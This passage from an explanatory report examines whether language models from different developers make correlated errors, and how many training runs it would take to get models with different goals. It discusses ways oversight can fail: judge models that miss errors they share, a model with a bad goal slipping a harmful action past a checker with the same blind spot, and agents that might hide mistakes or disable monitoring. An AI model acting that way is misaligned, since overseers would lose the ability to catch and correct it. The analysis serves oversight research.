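The random rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than the random rate. The random rates don't account for some answers being more tempting than others, and this could explain much of the excess agreement.

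The researchers also estimated how much various similarities between two models add to their agreement. The figures are in percentage points, and the last row combines the paper's separate estimates for each model's accuracy:

| What the two models have in common | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| The same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| The same architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

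On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement was about two points lower when the models came from different companies rather than the same one, while high accuracy in both models raised it by about six times as much. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how closely their errors matched.

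The effect of accuracy may be partly an artefact. An accurate model's remaining mistakes are probably mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some may actually be right answers that were marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, and two accurate models would both give those answers.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. For two related Meta models, the figure was 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the Google and Writer models, but a developer who paired them would probably gain almost nothing from the second.

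*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems. Its measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The baseline is the same quantity for two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But the baseline doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, so the measure may still overstate how alike the models are.

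In a study of rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from one model and 0.591 between answers from different models. If n answers all correlate at r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth 1.1, and thirty from different models 1.65. Using different models helped, but far less than counting the models would suggest. Models of the same family weren't distinguishably more correlated than models of different families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared errors by only about 5%.

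### When one model judges another

Shared mistakes weaken oversight. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from its own company. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-form answers and found that each judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations between judges' scores and this similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so a judge from another company can still be biased.

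Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so part of the agreement between the models is legitimate, but good applicants clearly did not get 20 independent chances to be noticed.

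### Open-ended answers

Open-ended requests leave more room for taste than questions with one right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were, with 1 for identical answers. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about 8 of the 25 models in the main analysis.

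Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request are bound to be similar. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of about 0.11, but answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range between models is hardly above what different ideas would produce. The count of 8 models is also hard to interpret. It would be 1 if each model's answers were unlike any other model's, and about 22 if it were impossible to tell which model wrote an answer.

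Some convergence remains. Answers from one model passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The preference may be only a default style, since one sentence weakened it this much.

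### What predicts shared failures

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write alike also fail alike. They had each of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer the questions in ten collections of tests five times. For each pair of models, their measure compares every answer one model gave to a question with every answer the other gave. For example, if the right answer is B, one model might answer C three times and B twice, while the other answers C twice, D once and B twice. Both models are right in 4 of the 25 pairings. Both answer C in 6 of the remaining 21, so the rate of shared wrong answers is 6/21, or 0.29.

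The baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers by using the other 36 models. In the example, each model is wrong 60% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.36/0.84 = 43% of the pairings where at least one is. If the other models' wrong answers to this question match half the time, the expected rate of matching wrong answers is 0.21. The excess over this rate, scaled as in Cohen's kappa, is 0.09. Over a whole test, the baseline assumes that the two models' errors are independent across questions, so a shared tendency to fail on hard questions counts as excess.

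To predict these shared failures, the researchers used the models' answers to the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with common patterns take less space together than separately. With C(x) for the compressed length of x, and xy for the two texts joined, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

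Two answers that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 bytes together have a distance of 0.67. If they compressed to 130 bytes together, the distance would be 0.25. The researchers then scrambled the answers to estimate how much of the distance depends only on how often each character occurs, and removed that part.

Pairs of models that were further apart on the corrected measure shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten collections. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing, which is a reason not to treat the open-ended results as evidence about errors. The excess rate of shared failures fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, so even the most distant pairs failed together more often than the baseline predicts.

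The relationship is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Its direction also depends on the correction, because greater uncorrected distance was associated with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou call company and architecture labels "weak proxies" for independence, based on the two earlier studies of wrong answers. They didn't compare their own measure with those labels, so it is unclear how much better that measure would be for choosing a second model.

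### Why separate developers might converge

The causes of this similarity are uncertain, partly because companies keep their training details private. Companies probably train on much of the same public text, and so on the same misconceptions. Models may also learn from text that other companies' models wrote, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Similar post-training objectives could also contribute, and Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. None of these studies tested the causes by experiment. In the refusal experiment, two models trained on different pretraining data were only slightly less alike than two separate runs on the same data, which may mean that ordinary differences between datasets matter little. But shared factual mistakes may depend more on the data than refusals do.

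### Shared errors are not shared goals

Most of the mistakes in these studies concern what a model believes or can work out, while its goal determines what it does with those beliefs. Models with different goals can therefore make the same mistakes, just as two opposing generals with the same faulty map will misjudge the same river crossing. Two models could also both aim to please whoever rates them, and so tell users what they want to hear, while one makes most of its mistakes in chemistry and the other in law.

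The same causes could still produce both similar errors and similar goals. If companies reward similar answers, their models may learn similar proxies, as Hubinger expected of models trained by the same basic process. Shared errors are weak evidence that the models have learned similar proxies. They also matter when the goals differ, because a model with a bad goal could get a harmful action past a checker with good goals but the same blind spot.

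Comparisons of the values that models express are more relevant to the question. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) found that pairs of models gave the same answer to its questions about values 74% of the time on average, with a rate of 76.8% for models from the same developer and 72.2% for models from different developers. A further analysis estimated the difference at 3.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 6.8). These rates aren't corrected for chance agreement, but they suggest that the developer makes only a small difference to such answers.

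A model's developer seems to matter more in close cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined the scenarios on which models disagreed most, each of which forced a choice between values. Models from the same company generally had similar priorities, and Anthropic's Claude models consistently emphasized ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. A model's company was less predictive of how much weight it gave to business effectiveness, personal growth or social equity. Because the researchers chose scenarios with high disagreement, the results can't show how often companies' models differ in general.

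*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values of leading models from their clinical decisions. The models' priorities differed substantially, and the study found no evidence that they varied less than those of a panel of physicians. This is some evidence against the idea that all developers' models have converged on one set of values, though it doesn't establish that the models vary as much as the physicians.

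The way researchers ask a question can also create or hide differences between models. In the survey experiment by Liu and colleagues, reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect of training on the models' opinions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) asked eight models about the same outcomes in several ways to try to separate each model's preferences from the effects of the method. Two of the eight, Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1, have the same base weights but different post-training, so the study also allows a comparison within one lineage.

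Stated values are only a model's answers to questions. For a developer who wants one company's model to check another's, it matters more whether agents built on the two models would hide a mistake or disable monitoring in the same situations, not just at the same rate.

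## How many runs it would take to get different goals

A developer could run one training recipe repeatedly until two of the models have different goals, instead of looking for a second developer. The number of runs needed depends on how often the recipe produces each goal. Nobody appears to have measured this for language models, so the probabilities in these calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

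### The chance that two runs differ

Suppose a recipe can produce several goals, and each run independently adopts goal j with probability p_j. The chance that two runs differ then follows in three steps:

1. The chance that both runs adopt goal j is p_j × p_j, or p_j².
2. Two runs can share only one goal at a time, so the chance that they share any goal is the sum of these squares.
3. Otherwise they differ, so P(differ) = 1 − Σ p_j².

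For two equally likely goals, this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If 98% of runs learn one proxy and 2% learn something else, it is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0004), or about 0.04. The chance that n runs all share a goal is Σ p_jⁿ, which gives the number of runs a developer needs to obtain at least two goals:

| How often each goal occurs | Chance that two runs differ | Runs for an even chance of two goals | Runs for a 95% chance |
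|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 54% | 2 | 6 |
| 90%, 10% | 18% | 7 | 29 |
| 98%, 2% | 4% | 35 | 149 |

These numbers depend mainly on how common the most common goal is. The third goal in the second row makes little difference.

A developer who has trained only a few runs can't tell which row applies. If 63% of runs would adopt some other goal, there is still about a 5% chance that none of three runs would adopt it. So three runs that agree are evidence only against other goals at least that common, while thirty are evidence against other goals that occur in 10% of runs or more.

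### A goal that turns up once in 512 runs

Some goals may be much rarer than 2%. Of the 512 maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, one competently preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true frequency of that preference is 1 in 512, the chance of meeting it at least once in n runs is

1 − (511/512)ⁿ

This is about 2% for 10 runs. An even chance takes 355 runs, and a 95% chance takes 1,533.

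Training the maze agents 355 times would take about 237 hours on one graphics processor. Repeating the pretraining from the refusal experiment 355 times would take about 264,000 hours, and repeating the seven-billion-weight runs by Madaan and colleagues that many times would take 5.4 million hours. The comparison is rough because the processors differ, but a developer of large models couldn't search for rare goals by repeating full training runs.

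The figure of 355 is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single case in 512 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for the frequency of such agents runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

| True frequency | Chance of meeting it in 10 runs | Runs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 92 | 10% | 64 |
| 1 in 512 | 2% | 355 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% | 14,000 |

Even this interval is too generous, because it assumes the researchers chose the preference before looking at the results, when they had searched the results for anything strange. Their appendix lists nine unusual agents among the 512, not counting one whose oddity was probably noise. One of the nine, Agent-1278, strongly preferred blue lines and lost its competence when it had to choose between a red line and a green one. At that rate, 40 runs give an even chance of producing at least one unusual agent. Several of the nine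 mainly lost capability, so a developer would need more than 40 runs for the same chance of finding an unusual goal, but probably fewer than it would take to find one particular goal chosen in advance.

### When the recipe decides for every run

These calculations assume that runs are independent. If the runs share a strong enough inductive bias, they may all end up with the same goals.

Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment, because one flood or one design fault can disable every backup at once. A common way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As explained by Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

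λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Failures in the (1 − β)λ part affect one component at a time, while those in the βλ part affect all of them together. So β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

The same idea applies to training runs. Suppose that with probability c the recipe forces one outcome on every run, and that otherwise each run draws its goal independently. Let q be the probability of an unwanted goal in either case. If the recipe forces the outcome, all n runs share the unwanted goal with probability q, which contributes cq. If it doesn't, they all draw it with probability qⁿ, which contributes (1 − c)qⁿ. Together,

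P(all n runs share the unwanted goal) = cq + (1 − c)qⁿ

With the illustrative values q = 0.5, c = 0.2 and n = 5, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.8 × 0.03125 = 0.025, so the probability is 0.125. Without a common cause, it would be 0.031.

| Runs | No common cause (c = 0) | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

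No number of runs brings the probability below 0.1, because the term cq doesn't contain n. Rausand and Lundteigen show the same behavior for hardware in this model, where the common-cause term is identical for a system of two components that needs one to work and a system of three that needs two. The chance of getting at least two different goals can't exceed 1 − c, which is 80% here.

Even a small common cause can greatly raise the chance that many backups all fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques, not training runs, that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The formula covers the cases in between. With c at only 0.01, the chance is about one in a thousand, ten million times the figure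 for independent failures.

A recipe might also make a goal more likely without forcing it. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes models that allow for this. He gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps, where only one has to start. If one pump has failed, conditions are probably hard on pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. With θ for the probability that a pump fails under given conditions,

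P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose half of all recipes produce the unwanted goal in 90% of their runs and the other half produce it in 10%. Across recipes, the probability that a run produces the goal has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so two runs of a randomly chosen recipe both produce it with probability 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41. The probability that every run produces it is 0.30 for five runs and 0.003 for fifty.

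The floor of cq exists only if some recipes completely determine the outcome. If they only tilt it strongly, enough runs would produce a different goal. But few developers could repeat a large pretraining run even five times, and with five runs the tilt in this example gives a worse result than the 0.125 in the earlier example.

### Measuring the common cause

Engineers set β by expert judgement, checklists or records of real failures. A 1987 checklist assigns a β of 0.30 to a system with the worst rating on every factor and 0.001 to one with the best. Littlewood cites records of real equipment that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. Littlewood also cites the example of a system with three components, two of which must work, that has to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands, but with realistic common causes it can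 fail only about 5 times. These values come from hardware and are no guide to c for training runs.

Training more seeds of one recipe doesn't measure c either, because c is the share of recipes that force an outcome. More seeds can show whether that one recipe forces its outcome, since a single run with a different goal proves that it doesn't. If q = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and five runs all have the unwanted goal, there is an 80% chance (0.1/0.125) that the recipe forced it. Estimating c takes many recipes, each run at least twice from the start and tested in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

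If q is 0.5, two runs of one recipe agree with probability c + (1 − c)/2. A researcher who found that the two runs agreed in 60 recipes out of 100 would estimate c at 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.1. Even 200 runs would therefore barely distinguish a c of 0.2 from no common cause.

The insecure-code experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein had a layout of this kind. Of the 11 open models tested on both seeds, two became misaligned on both, three on one and six on neither. The general estimate for two runs is

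c = [P(both) − q²] / (q − q²)

Seven of the 22 runs became misaligned, so q is 0.318. Both runs became misaligned for 2 of the 11 models, a rate of 0.182, compared with an expected 0.101 if the runs were independent. This gives a c of about 0.37, but counting Llama-3.1-70B's borderline run as misaligned raises it to 0.61. An estimate that changes this much with one borderline run is too unreliable to be of much use. It is also based on test scores rather than goals, and the seeds changed only the fine-tuning.

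The correlation between refusal profiles can't take the place of c either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that this correlation was almost as high between models trained on different data as between runs on the same data. The correlation also compares two models over many prompts, while c concerns how often one recipe gives all its runs the same outcome. The share of the variance in overall refusal rates that came from the pretraining data is closer in form to c, but it concerns how often models refuse, not what goals they pursue.

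Even a good estimate of c would describe only the average case. Littlewood discusses an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and several versions shared faults. A system built from three of them might fail completely on a given input or not at all, depending on which three the builder picked. Similarly, a developer with two or three runs could be much better or worse off than the formula predicts.

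### Changing the recipe between runs

Because a common cause acts through the recipe, a developer can weaken it by changing the recipe between runs. Littlewood analyses this for two types of component, A and B:

P(both fail) = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same conditions tend to make both types fail, and negative if conditions that make one type fail more often make the other fail less often. Suppose training uses two equally common kinds of task. Recipe A produces an unwanted goal in 80% of runs on the first kind and 20% on the second, and recipe B does the reverse, so each recipe produces it in half of its runs. Two runs of recipe A on the same task both produce the unwanted goal with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. If one run uses each recipe, the probability is 0.16, below the 0.25 expected if the runs were independent.

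Littlewood thinks the covariance probably isn't negative in practice. Even so, if two types fail equally often on average, the worst case is that they respond identically to every condition, which is no worse than using one type twice.

How much a developer gains from using different recipes therefore depends on what those recipes still have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen use the term "coupling factor" for a property that exposes several components to the same cause of failure, and their examples include shared design, software and procedures. In training, the obvious coupling factors are the pretraining text and the way graders reward answers. A developer who changes only the optimizer or the architecture leaves both unchanged.
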